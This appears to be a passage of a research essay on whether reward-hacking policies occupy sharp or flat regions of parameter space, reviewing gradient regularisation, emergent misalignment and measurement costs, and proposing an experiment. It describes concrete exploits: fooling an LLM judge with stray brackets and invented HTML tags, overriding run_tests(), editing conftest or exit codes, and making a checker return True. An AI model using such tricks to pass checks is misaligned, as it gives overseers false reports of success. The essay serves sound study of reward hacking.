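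The proposed explanation is implicit gradient regularisation, the tendency of ordinary training steps to favour gentler slopes. Continuing to train after the reward levels off would give this effect time to move the policy somewhere flatter before the next reset. Longer gaps between resets improved the results, but every run had 1,500 steps, so longer gaps also meant fewer resets and a stronger KL penalty overall.

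Their second reason why lowering the penalty in stages falls short is that a reset keeps the policy close to a good region it has already found. That could help whether or not the region is flat. The abstract on the ICML page states that resets implicitly use gradient regularisation, while the later abstract claims only that resets find flatter regions where the reward is more accurate.

### Hacking a judge

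Resets regularise the gradient indirectly, if at all, so Ackermann and colleagues also tried penalising it explicitly. They first did this in RLHF, training Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions. A small GPT-4.1 model supplied the preferences and judged the results. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. They repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, though resets did slightly better than both with the most accurate reward model.

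The most dramatic results come from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one version of the experiment, a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B-Instruct, read each response alongside the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems, which a program measured for both versions. The figures for the 0.5B model are averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

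| Training | 0.5B, program as checker | 1.5B, program as checker | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the 1.5B model was far less accurate after training than before. Ackermann and colleagues describe policies that learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. In the 0.5B model, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The gradient grew as the hacking began.

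This is strong evidence that gradient regularisation helps, but the comparison with the KL penalty is less secure. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for the maths tasks, so a better KL setting might have narrowed the gap. They tried two learning rates both with gradient regularisation and with no regularisation, but report no such search for the KL penalty.

The penalty also improved accuracy by about 3 to 4 points when a program checked the answers, so some of its benefit may be unrelated to preventing the model from fooling a judge. Ackermann and colleagues found a similar benefit on MATH, a harder set of problems. After the first 250 steps, ordinary training improved the model on the easiest fifth of the questions and made it worse on the rest, while training with gradient regularisation improved it on all of them. They call the focus on easy questions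 a form of reward hacking, but this is a loose use of the term because correct answers to easy questions are still correct.

In the experiments with a judge, where there was a clear exploit, the paper tracks the length of the gradient but not how far the return fell when the weights changed. It measures sharpness only in other experiments, which had no clear exploit.

### Could the penalty work if exploits were no sharper?

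The earlier example of a policy with two responses, which is equally flat at its honest end and its exploit end, shows that it could. With the gradient penalty, training follows

slope of return × (1 − 2γ × curvature of return)

On the honest side the return curves upwards, most strongly when the probability of the exploit is about 21%, where the curvature is 0.048. If γ is more than about 10.4, the bracket is negative at that point and training makes the exploit less likely. With γ = 20, a policy that starts out exploiting 1% of the time settles at about 6%, while one that starts at 50% ends up always exploiting.

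The penalty stops the first policy from adopting the exploit because the slope between the honest answer and the exploit is steep, even though the exploit itself is no sharper than the honest answer. If the honest answer earned more and the policy started as an exploiter, the same penalty would keep it from becoming honest. The example also explains a gradient that grows as hacking begins, because the slope is steepest when the two responses are equally likely. By the time the exploit has taken over, the gradient is as small as it was at the start.

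In practice the method differs from the formula. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the penalty's effect from two gradients, one computed at the current weights and the other after a small step along the first. In the maths experiments they set γ equal to the size of that step. According to their pseudocode, the first gradient then cancels, leaving only the second. The resulting update is the same as SAM's, except for clipping and the size of the step.

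Ackermann and colleagues save time by computing the second gradient from the old responses, without reweighting them or sampling new ones from the moved policy. This leaves out the score × scoreᵀ term in the curvature of the return. In the two-response example with the average reward as the baseline, the penalty then has no effect. In their theory of SAM for language models, Kim and colleagues treat the score × scoreᵀ term as the flatness correction and argue that the other term approximately cancels.

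Ackermann and colleagues compared the three options on Pythia 1B, with one run at each of four penalty strengths. The best score was 58.4% with reused responses, 54.6% with reweighted ones and 53.0% with new ones. They attribute the poor result for new responses to extra noise in the gradient. With so few runs, the differences could be chance. If they are real, the method did worse the closer it came to penalising the steepness of the return, which makes flatness a less convincing explanation of its success. If these are win rates on the same test as before, all three are below the 62.2% that Pythia 1B reached with an ordinary KL penalty, though other settings may have differed.

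### Brittle and sturdy exploits

The exploit in the judge experiment is a string of formatting that happens to confuse one small model. Such an exploit is brittle if changing its details removes the reward. A wrong answer scores highly with the right combination of tags but badly without them, so two responses with nearly the same meaning get very different rewards, as the theory describes.

Other exploits keep their reward when the details change. For example, a coding agent that can edit the tests that will judge its work can delete them, rewrite the expected outputs, or make the test command always report success. Each of these works on almost any problem and can be written in many ways. Most of the responses closest in meaning to a successful edit are also successful edits, so the theory gives no reason to expect a sharp peak.

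The honest solution could easily be sharper than the exploit. Suppose a change to the weights gives the model a 0.1% chance of making a fatal error at each token. A working program of 200 tokens still passes 82% of the time, and a ten-token exploit passes 99% of the time. The gap may be smaller in practice because real programs can survive some errors, but a long solution that has to be right throughout has more places to fail. A program with one comparison reversed is also very close to a correct program in both wording and meaning, but it fails the tests, so the sharp difference in reward between the two reflects an accurate checker.

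Ackermann and colleagues concede that their method could favour "flat but incorrect maxima", in which case it might cause reward hacking and a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They saw no such case and knew of no proxy reward with such maxima. Tests that an agent can edit seem plausible candidates, as do some of the cheats that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Ackermann and colleagues didn't try their method on exploits of this kind, and they warn that users who rely on it may miss other kinds of reward hacking.

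### Sharp reward models for images

A second 2026 paper, Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, reports a correlation between sharpness and reward hacking, but the sharpness is the reward model's. A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. A reward model scores the finished image, and training passes the gradient of that score back through the image to the diffusion model's weights. The diffusion model thus learns from the slope of the reward model, whereas an ordinary policy gradient uses only the value of the reward. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking in this setting to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels fool a classifier.

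One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model and tracked sharpness, defined as the largest drop in an image's score that a small change to the image can cause. It used two other reward models as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one stand-in's scores and −0.67 with the other's. Images in sharp regions of the reward model therefore tended to score worse on the stand-ins, which supports the link between a sharp proxy and an inaccurate one. But these measurements were made during training, when many things change together, and they don't show how the generator's return changes when its weights move.

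Their training method bears more directly on that question. It finds the small change to the image, the generator's weights, or both that lowers the reward most, and trains on the reduced reward. The version that changes only the weights is SAM applied to the policy. The table compares that version with ordinary training on each score, for four ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Fine-tuning method | Reward used in training | PickScore (stand-in) | ImageReward (stand-in) |
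|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | +0.96 | +0.11 | +0.031 |
| AlignProp | +6.44 | +1.08 | +0.479 |
| ReFL | +0.82 | +0.05 | +0.088 |
| DRTune | −0.12 | −0.08 | +0.011 |

All the scores rose for three of the methods, but so did the reward used in training, so the generator may simply have trained better. A higher stand-in score at the same training reward would be clearer evidence of less reward hacking. Changing both the image and the weights gave the best scores throughout. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human judges, but they say it was too small to be conclusive.

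### A worse solution that was more stable

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a case where the worse of two solutions was more stable. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts behaving badly in general. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

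Another goal was to train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. Mixing in good advice from other areas didn't work, but adding a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on non-medical questions did. The resulting narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

To compare the two solutions, Turner and colleagues added noise to the fine-tuned weights:

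new weights = √(1 − ε²) × old weights + ε × noise

with the noise at right angles to the old weights. At every noise level, the loss on the bad medical advice rose faster for the narrow model. This was true of all three kinds of fine-tuning they tried, from a single added vector to LoRA matrices of rank 32. The broadly misaligned model also reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the weights. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it became broadly misaligned.

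The flatter solution was more harmful, contrary to the general claim that bad solutions are sharp. Training reached the broad solution because it fitted the data better and more easily.

The comparison still isn't between an exploit and an intended policy, because both models give bad medical advice. The narrow model also had to satisfy an extra condition, which may have made it more sensitive for the same reason that extra labels shrank basins in the classifier experiments. Training moved away from the narrow model once the KL penalty was removed, so it wasn't at a minimum of the ordinary training loss. An intended policy can likewise fall short of an optimum when a nearby exploit gets higher reward.

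The noise test may also exaggerate the difference. If the noise has the same length as the fine-tuned weights, as the formula suggests, larger weights move farther at the same ε. The narrow solutions typically worked best with larger weights. If a narrow solution's weights were twice as large as those of its broad counterpart, the same ε would move them twice as far, and with equal curvature the loss would rise about four times as much.

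*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable emergent misalignment is under further training. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but the results depended heavily on small properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, although this depended largely on the lengths of the responses. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These findings don't contradict the results with random noise, because a solution can tolerate noise in its weights and still change quickly when the data push it in a particular direction.

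The largest caveat is that Turner and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. In a reply to a reader, one of them suggested that the narrow model does worse because it must classify each question as medical or not, and the supervised loss penalises mistakes heavily. Suppose the broad model gives each target response a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives a probability of 0.6 on 95% of questions, but it misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the target response a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is worse, at 0.83, even though its average probability is higher, at 0.57. If training instead gave a reward of 1 for each target response, the narrow model would average 0.57 and the broad one 0.5, so the narrow model would do better.

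## Why has the geometry of reward-hacking policies hardly ever been measured?

A direct test of premise 3 would train an exploit policy and an intended policy under the same reward, then measure the sharpness, volume or LLC around each. Nobody seems to have published one. Four searches of arXiv and one general web search on 5 December 2026 found no such comparison. The queries covered the sharpness of reward-hacking policies compared with intended ones, the LLC of reward-hacking policies, and the flatness of language models after reinforcement learning. The searches could have missed papers that use other terms, and they couldn't find companies' unpublished work.

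### How close the nearest work comes

Ackermann and colleagues came closest when they measured sharpness during a summarisation run, but that run had no separate exploit and intended policies to compare. Elliott and colleagues measured the LLCs of several policies under one reward, but the intended policy earned the most reward. Turner and colleagues compared two solutions, but both gave bad medical advice and neither came from reinforcement learning.

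The most carefully controlled comparison of two policies is Kim and colleagues' test of language models trained with and without SAM. They used the same 32 prompts for both models, with six responses to each, and applied the same random weight changes. The same design could compare an exploit policy with an intended one. However, neither model had learned a known exploit, and the test measured the loss on stored responses, not the return. Estimating the return directly would also require more than 192 responses, because at a pass rate near 50%, that many could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 0.1.

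Other papers measure related properties. The top search result for sharp reward-hacking policies, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measures how a reward model's score changes when the image changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a policy whose neighbors within a small KL divergence all get high reward. This differs from flatness in parameter space, because a large weight change that doesn't affect the outputs produces zero KL divergence.

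The top result for LLCs and reward hacking was *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for planning. It defines

hacking gradient = gradient of training objective − a × gradient of true correctness

where a is a positive constant. The length of this gradient is the most that a weight change of length 1 can widen the gap between the two, to a first approximation. It shows how steeply hacking increases from the current weights, but not how wide the basin is once a policy has become an exploit.

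### The cost of measuring a return

Researchers need rollouts, which are responses or episodes sampled from the policy and scored, to estimate the return at one point in parameter space. With a pass/fail reward and a pass rate near 50%, the variance of one score is about 0.25. If a policy and its perturbed neighbour each get n rollouts, the standard error of the difference between their estimated returns is about √(0.5/n). Each policy therefore needs about 20,000 rollouts for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

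One such point isn't enough to describe a basin. The table assumes 320 points, from two policies, 32 random directions for each and five distances along each direction. The last column uses timings that Ackermann and colleagues report for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with eight GH200 chips. Generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the estimate assumes that each step produced 1,024 responses, the stated batch size.

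| Smallest fall to detect | Rollouts per policy per point | Total rollouts | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 256,000 | 31 minutes |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 6.4 million | 13 hours |
| 0.005 | 80,000 | 25.6 million | 51 hours |

Generation is the slow part. In the same experiments, updating the weights took only 0.06 seconds, or 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation. Rollouts would take far longer for coding agents, because each one can involve many actions and a full run of the tests.

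Using too few rollouts can also make a landscape look sharper than it is. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) estimated the return around a simulated humanoid robot's policy. The landscape looked jagged with the small samples typical of training, and good points were impossible to tell from bad ones, but it looked fairly smooth with a million state-action pairs per point.

This noise could bias a comparison between an exploit and an intended policy. Suppose changing the weights doesn't lower either policy's return, and researchers test 32 directions with 800 rollouts each and record the worst result. An intended policy that passes 50% of the time would appear to lose about 0.037, because the worst of 32 noisy estimates is usually well below the true value. An exploit that passes 99% of the time would appear to lose only about 0.007, because its scores vary less. The intended policy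 would look five times sharper because of noise alone.

Testing both networks on the same prompts reduces the number of rollouts needed, because it removes the noise that comes from some prompts being easier than others. If a policy passes half its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, differences between prompts account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. Removing that 0.16 cuts the number of rollouts from 20,000 to 7,200.

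Sharing random seeds can reduce the number of samples needed even further. Both networks then choose tokens using the same random numbers, so a small weight change leaves many responses identical. If only 5% of the paired responses differ in whether they pass, 2,000 pairs are enough. However, one changed token can alter everything after it, so sharing seeds helps less with long responses and large weight changes.

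Reweighting old responses avoids new rollouts, but it also works badly for long responses. Suppose a weight change shifts the log-probability of each token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, these shifts add up and reduce the effective sample size to about 8% of the original. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the effective sample size falls below 0.01% of the original.

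A classifier has none of these problems. Its test set is fixed, so each network needs only one pass per image, and the difference in loss between two networks on those images is exact. A language model needs a pass for every token it generates, and the generated text is still a random sample.

### The cost of curvature and the LLC

Measures that use more of the landscape than a few random directions can take even more compute. *TuneAhead* (2026), which uses a short trial run to predict how well fine-tuning will go, rejects estimates of total curvature as unstable and far too compute-intensive for large language models. Instead, it adds random noise to the weights and records the average rise in loss.

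Each LLC estimate by Elliott and colleagues used five chains of weight updates, with 6,000 steps per chain and 4,800 gridworld levels per step, for a total of 144 million levels. Supervised learning usually needs four chains, but they added a fifth because the regret was noisier. Generating 144 million language-model responses at the speed in the table would take 12 days on eight chips. Nobody has worked out suitable settings for a language model, which might need fewer responses per step or many more steps.

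The compute required is therefore a serious obstacle to estimating LLCs and to measuring large models. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of simple perturbation tests on small models, because many research groups could run eight chips for 13 hours.

### Policies that haven't reached an optimum

The LLC has its usual meaning only at a local optimum, and many training runs end before reaching one. Ackermann and colleagues trained on a general instruction-following dataset for 500 or 1,000 steps and used early stopping based on the training win rate. In their summarisation runs, the gradient fell substantially only after the reward had levelled off.

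Stopping training early makes sense for someone who wants a good model, especially if further training would lead to more reward hacking, but it leaves few fully trained exploit policies to study. Nobody has surveyed how often training is stopped early for this reason, so we can only infer how important this obstacle is.

An LLC estimate can be badly wrong when the policy isn't at an optimum. Elliott and colleagues warn that the sampling chain can end up training the policy, by finding weights that do better than the starting point. This could easily happen to a policy that does the intended task under a hackable reward. They multiplied the average rise in regret along each chain by 1,000, so if the chain drifts towards the exploit and its average regret is 0.05 below the starting value, the estimate is −50, even though a true LLC can't be negative.

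Holding the chain closer to the starting point reduces the drift, but it can also make the rise in regret so small that noise dominates. If the chain is held more loosely, it may drift until the policy is no better than a generic one. Regret then stops rising, unlike the usual loss in supervised learning, which has no upper limit. If rewards range from 0 to 1, regret can rise by at most 1, so this version of the estimator can't give a value above 1,000. Measuring a larger LLC would require a larger multiplier and new settings.

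Perturbation tests don't require an optimum, because averaging over opposite directions, as Ahmed and colleagues did, cancels the slope. So the fact that LLC estimation needs an optimum helps explain the lack of LLC measurements, but not the lack of simpler ones.

### One model can do both

A language model can cheat on some prompts and work honestly on others, though the phrase "exploit policy" suggests one that always cheats. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post imagined a model that learns to "hack in hard problems and be nice in easy ones". Such a model would be a single point in parameter space, so both behaviours would share the same basin.

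A single sharpness figure for a model that cheats on only some prompts would mix its cheating with its honest behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its prompts, and a certain weight change lowers its average reward by 0.3 on those prompts and by 0.05 on the others. The overall fall is 0.1, which an entirely honest model could also show. Researchers could report the two groups of prompts separately, but this would compare the sharpness of two behaviours, not the width of two basins.

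Some definitions of reward hacking don't refer to a point in parameter space. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking as an update that raises the return on the training reward but lowers the return on the intended one. By this definition, a policy that has settled permanently on an exploit is no longer hacking, because it has stopped changing.

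It isn't known whether separate basins are common. Another commenter asked whether a path of low loss connects the narrowly misaligned model to the broadly misaligned one, which would make them parts of one connected region. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by changing the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that were better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. This could mean that no such minimum exists, or that their schedules didn't reach it. The answer could also differ for reinforcement learning with an exploit.

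### Missing labels and private models

Researchers need some knowledge of the true reward to tell an exploit from an intended policy, and in RLHF they often don't have it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the true target as an unknown utility and the learned reward as only a substitute for it. Even the gold model in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments only approximates the true reward and has its own errors.

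Needing the true reward is less of an obstacle than it seems, because researchers can calculate the sharpness of the proxy return without it. They need the true reward only to tell which policies are hacking. If people can recognise the exploit, labelling 400 responses lets researchers estimate to within about 5 percentage points how often a policy uses it. For maths problems, a program can do the labelling. Small simulated worlds avoid the problem entirely. For example, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a gap between proxy and true reward into its environment.

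Access to weights is a harder limit for the most capable models. METR could observe GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by giving it tasks, but measuring the basin around it would require changing the model's weights and rerunning it many times. Outside researchers can't do this because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models. A full comparison would also need the original rewards and training environments, because the return depends on both.

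But models being private can't explain why these measurements are so rare at small scale. Ackermann and colleagues used public Pythia and Qwen models and released their implementation, and their judge experiment produced a policy that had clearly learned to hack.

### Where the effort went

Most of the closely related papers propose a way to prevent reward hacking or improve training, and measure geometry only to explain why their method works. Ackermann and colleagues report sharpness in one experiment, and Kim and colleagues report flatness for one pair of models. The cleaning gridworld paper uses the environment's known reward gap to measure how well its remedy works.

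These priorities are reasonable. A method that reduces reward hacking is useful immediately, even if the explanation for it is wrong, whereas finding that one exploit is sharper than one honest policy wouldn't by itself tell a developer what to change. None of these papers gives a reason for leaving out the comparison, so the claim that these incentives caused the gap is an inference from what researchers published.

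### Is the measurement worth making?

One view is that the gap hardly matters in practice, because developers can test behaviour directly. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it cheats, and a few hundred responses can give a fair estimate. The width of the model's basin makes no difference to the person using it.

The usual reply is that behavioural tests measure the current policy but can't show what training will select next. Suppose a model uses an exploit once in 10,000 responses. A test with 400 responses has a 96% chance of missing it. A training run with 1,024 responses per step would sample it about once every ten steps, and could soon start to reinforce it.

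But that example supports running a bigger behavioural test. About 30,000 responses would give a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, far fewer than the 6.4 million used to map the landscape. And the immediate effect of the next update depends on the slope at the current weights, as in the hacking gradient, not on the width of the exploit's basin.

Repeating the training run is another way to find out what training selects. Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly a million rollouts. The 6.4 million rollouts needed for the measurement would therefore be enough to train the model six more times and see how often it learned the exploit. For a small model, this would answer the question more directly, but it isn't practical when a single run takes a very large amount of compute.

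Researchers also have ways to predict the outcome of training without measuring the geometry of basins. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on the test prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Still, we have some reason to want a better theory of what training selects. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data would cause broad misalignment. The broad solution's greater stability is a possible explanation, but researchers measured it after they knew about the behaviour, so the measurements don't show that geometry could have predicted it.

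The best reason to measure the geometry of exploits is to learn when to trust methods that favour flat regions. Repeated training runs can show that gradient regularisation stops a particular exploit, but not whether it worked because that exploit was sharp. If it did, the method is likely to fail against a flat exploit.

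## What would a convincing comparison have to show?

A convincing comparison would have to show that an exploit policy and an intended policy differ in sharpness under the same reward, and that this difference affects which policy training reaches. The design proposed here combines published methods, but nobody has yet run it as a whole.

Researchers train the same starting model twice, once with a loophole in the reward and once without it, and evaluate both policies on the reward that has the loophole. They then increase the pressure towards flat regions and see whether the model hacks less.

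### Environments with a known loophole

The experiment needs a loophole that researchers can open and close, a separate check on true success, and an open-weight model that learns the exploit through reinforcement learning. The coding environment in *Steering RL Training* (2025) comes closest. It gives Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, LeetCode programming problems with a note in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. When the loophole is open, the model can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. Researchers run the original tests separately to check whether the program works.

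Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. With the loophole open, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. These models hacked about 79% of the time in evaluation, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the paper version of this work, adds a medical conversation environment in which sycophancy earns part of the reward.

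In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can change both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. A few lines of code can check exactly whether the model solved the original puzzle. Of the eight models they trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. Several others did so after supervised fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks.

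*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses hard competition problems and two exploits. One uses the program's exit code, and the other uses conftest, a configuration file for the testing tool pytest. The researchers read 400 submissions that their rule had labelled as hacks and found that all of them were, so false alarms are rare. This check doesn't measure how many hacks the rule misses. Some experiments rely on prompting, and others first train the model on synthetic documents.

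*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes djinn, a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable checker, and a single secure checker gives the true result. EleutherAI taught the exploits by supervised fine-tuning, so researchers using djinn would have to add the reinforcement learning themselves.

| Environment | Starting models with public weights | How the model learns the exploit | Check on true success |
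|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems, replaceable tests | Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning alone | Original tests |
| Arithmetic puzzles, editable files | Qwen and Llama models | Reinforcement learning, usually after fine-tuning on some hacks | Exact arithmetic |
| Competition problems, exit-code and conftest exploits | Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | Prompting or synthetic documents, then reinforcement learning | Rule with hand-checked labels |
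| djinn | Qwen and GPT-OSS models | Supervised fine-tuning | Secure checker |

Other well-known test sets are less suitable. *School of Reward Hacks* also teaches hacking by supervised fine-tuning. *ImpossibleBench* gives models incorrect unit tests and checks whether the models tamper with them. *Steering RL Training* avoided such tests because they can leave a model unsure which instruction to follow. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants detectable loopholes in 89 terminal tasks, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tools and tasks with exploitable shortcuts. Both are built to test existing agents, not to train new ones.

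These projects mainly provide environments and code. Even published weights from their training runs would rarely form a matched pair, so the experiment requires training new policies. A LeetCode run takes about three hours on four H200 GPUs, which makes twenty or more runs feasible.

### Is the intended policy an optimum under the open reward?

Both runs should use the same starting weights, problems and prompts. In *Steering RL Training*, the prompt for the closed environment didn't mention an evaluation function, so the two sets of models were trained with different prompts as well as different rewards. Researchers could keep the prompt identical and close the loophole by running the real tests where the model's code can't replace them.

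Measuring each policy under its own reward would compare points on two different landscapes. Elliott and colleagues point out that gridworld policies trained with different settings can be compared by estimating every LLC under one fixed regret function. This works because those policies remain local minima of regret when the settings change. But an intended policy may stop being a local optimum as soon as the loophole becomes available.

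Suppose the intended policy hacks with probability h and otherwise passes with probability q, and a hack earns c. If some change to the weights raises the log-odds of hacking and does nothing else, the return changes at the rate

h(1 − h)(c − q)

With c = 1, this is positive unless the policy solves every problem, so an intended policy that fails some problems is not at an optimum.

Researchers can also test this directly by opening the loophole and continuing to train the intended policy. If the policy doesn't start hacking, that may be because it never sampled a hack. A policy that hacks once in 100,000 responses has a 60% chance of producing no hacks in 200 steps of 256 responses. To rule this out, researchers could lightly fine-tune the policy until it hacks about 1% of the time, then see whether hacking grows or dies out.

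If hacking grows, researchers have to change the reward before they can meaningfully compare basins. They can use the original tests to identify hacks, then choose how much reward a hack receives. *Steering RL Training* includes an extreme case, in which a penalty cancels a hack's entire correctness reward. Hacking stayed near 0%, and the models solved more problems than those trained with the loophole closed.

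Equal average returns aren't enough for a tie, because a policy that mixes intended solutions and hacks can score higher. Suppose the intended policy passes 90% of the time on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If every hack gets a reward of 0.5, the intended policy and one that always hacks both average 0.5. But a policy that hacks only the hard problems averages 0.7, so neither original policy is at an optimum. Setting the reward for hacking each problem to the intended policy's pass rate on it, here 0.9 or 0.1, removes the incentive to mix. Giving each hack a reward of 1 with that probability, and 0 otherwise, also makes the two policies' rewards equally noisy.

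If the exploit and the intended behavior earn exactly the same return, a policy can mix them in any proportion without changing its return. A path of constant return may then connect the exploit policy and the intended policy within a single basin. Researchers can look for a simple path by measuring the return along the straight line between the two sets of weights, as Hoy and colleagues did for evolution strategies and GRPO. If the return never dips along that line, researchers can't treat the policies as separate basins and compare their widths, but they can still compare how flat the return is around each policy.

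### What else should match

Entropy matters because nearly deterministic policies tend to look flat regardless of their behavior. The sampling method can also change how often a model hacks. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned before reinforcement learning hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 85.0% when it sampled tokens from its own probabilities. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone, the rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. They suggest that the larger model had collapsed onto one stereotyped hack. The models differ in size, training and exploit, so it isn't clear which of these explains the contrast. Whatever the explanation, a sharpness comparison should fix the sampling method and use policies with similar entropy.

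Distance from the starting model and the number of training steps can also affect sharpness, partly because weights often grow during training. Runs matched on one may differ on the other, since an exploit run might move further in the same number of steps. Researchers could save a checkpoint every ten steps and compare the runs twice, once at equal steps and once at equal distance. A difference in sharpness that appears in only one comparison would be weak evidence.

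The exploit policy has also learned to write an extra function called run_tests(). A third training run could reward the model for adding a harmless function of similar length while keeping the real tests. If the resulting policy is as flat as the exploit policy, the flatness probably comes from learning a simple rule and has little to do with hacking.

### Measuring the neighbourhoods

Because of the rescaling problem, researchers should set the size of each perturbation by how much it changes the policy's outputs, and not by raw distance in parameter space. The measurement could go as follows:

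1. Choose a random direction, giving each weight matrix a share of the noise in proportion to its size.
2. Use a binary search to find the distance at which the average KL divergence from the original policy reaches a chosen value. Stored responses from the original policy are enough for this step.
3. Sample new responses from the perturbed policy, and record the proxy return and the true return.
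4. Repeat with the opposite direction, with other directions, and with several values of the KL divergence.

The LeetCode runs used LoRA, which stores each weight change as a product of two small matrices, so the rescaling problem also affects noise added to those matrices. Researchers should multiply the matrices together and then add noise to the full weights.

Pinsker's inequality helps with choosing the KL values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of k nats per response can change the return by at most √(k/2). The last column gives the number of responses to sample from each policy so that a change of that size equals two standard errors, at a pass rate near 50%.

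| KL divergence per response | Largest possible change in return | Responses per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4 |

Actual changes will usually be smaller than the maximum. A change one tenth of the maximum takes 100 times as many responses to detect, so values between 0.1 and 1 are the most practical.

Fixing the KL divergence separates two properties that a raw weight distance mixes together: how far the weights must move to change the behaviour by a given amount, and how much the reward falls as a result of that change. For example, with the string that fools a judge only when every token is right, it can take a large weight change to alter the behaviour, but a small change in behaviour can still remove much of the reward. The results should therefore report the distance from step 2 alongside the fall in return.

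Sullivan and colleagues found that random directions can miss steep drops, so the test should also include the direction of the policy gradient and the direction towards the other policy in the pair.

The true return helps to explain how nearby policies behave. Suppose a perturbation lowers an exploit policy's proxy return by 0.1. If the true return rises by 0.08, the nearby policies have started solving problems, but if it stays at zero, the exploit has merely stopped working. If perturbing an intended policy raises its proxy return while lowering its true return, the perturbation has introduced hacks.

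An estimate of local volume would add information from many directions at once. Scherlis and Belrose note that defining the neighbourhood by KL divergence lets them study networks far from a local minimum, which would help if the intended policy fails the earlier check. Their measure doesn't involve the reward, so it can show how precisely the weights have to be set to produce a behaviour, but not how much the return depends on that behaviour. For a fine-tuned model, it would make sense to replace the initialisation distribution with one centred on the starting model, because pretraining would otherwise account for nearly all of the result.

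Researchers should use many seeds and estimate LLCs only for policies that pass the check. In the third phase of the gridworld experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the standard deviation across runs was about a quarter of the mean. With that much variation, researchers could detect a difference of at least about 23% with ten runs per condition, or at least about 42% with three.

### Brittle and sturdy exploits

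One exploit can't represent all exploits, so the experiment should include a brittle one and a sturdy one and report them separately. Overwriting the tests looks sturdy because the models in *Steering RL Training* found many ways to do it, including returning immediately, printing results without checking them, and writing wrong test cases that fit their own wrong answers.

The arithmetic environment allows a comparison between two exploits of the same task. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues' larger model almost always changed the checking function to return True. The smaller model changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Changing the target is probably more brittle, because the model loses the reward if an arithmetic mistake makes the new target differ from the expression's value.

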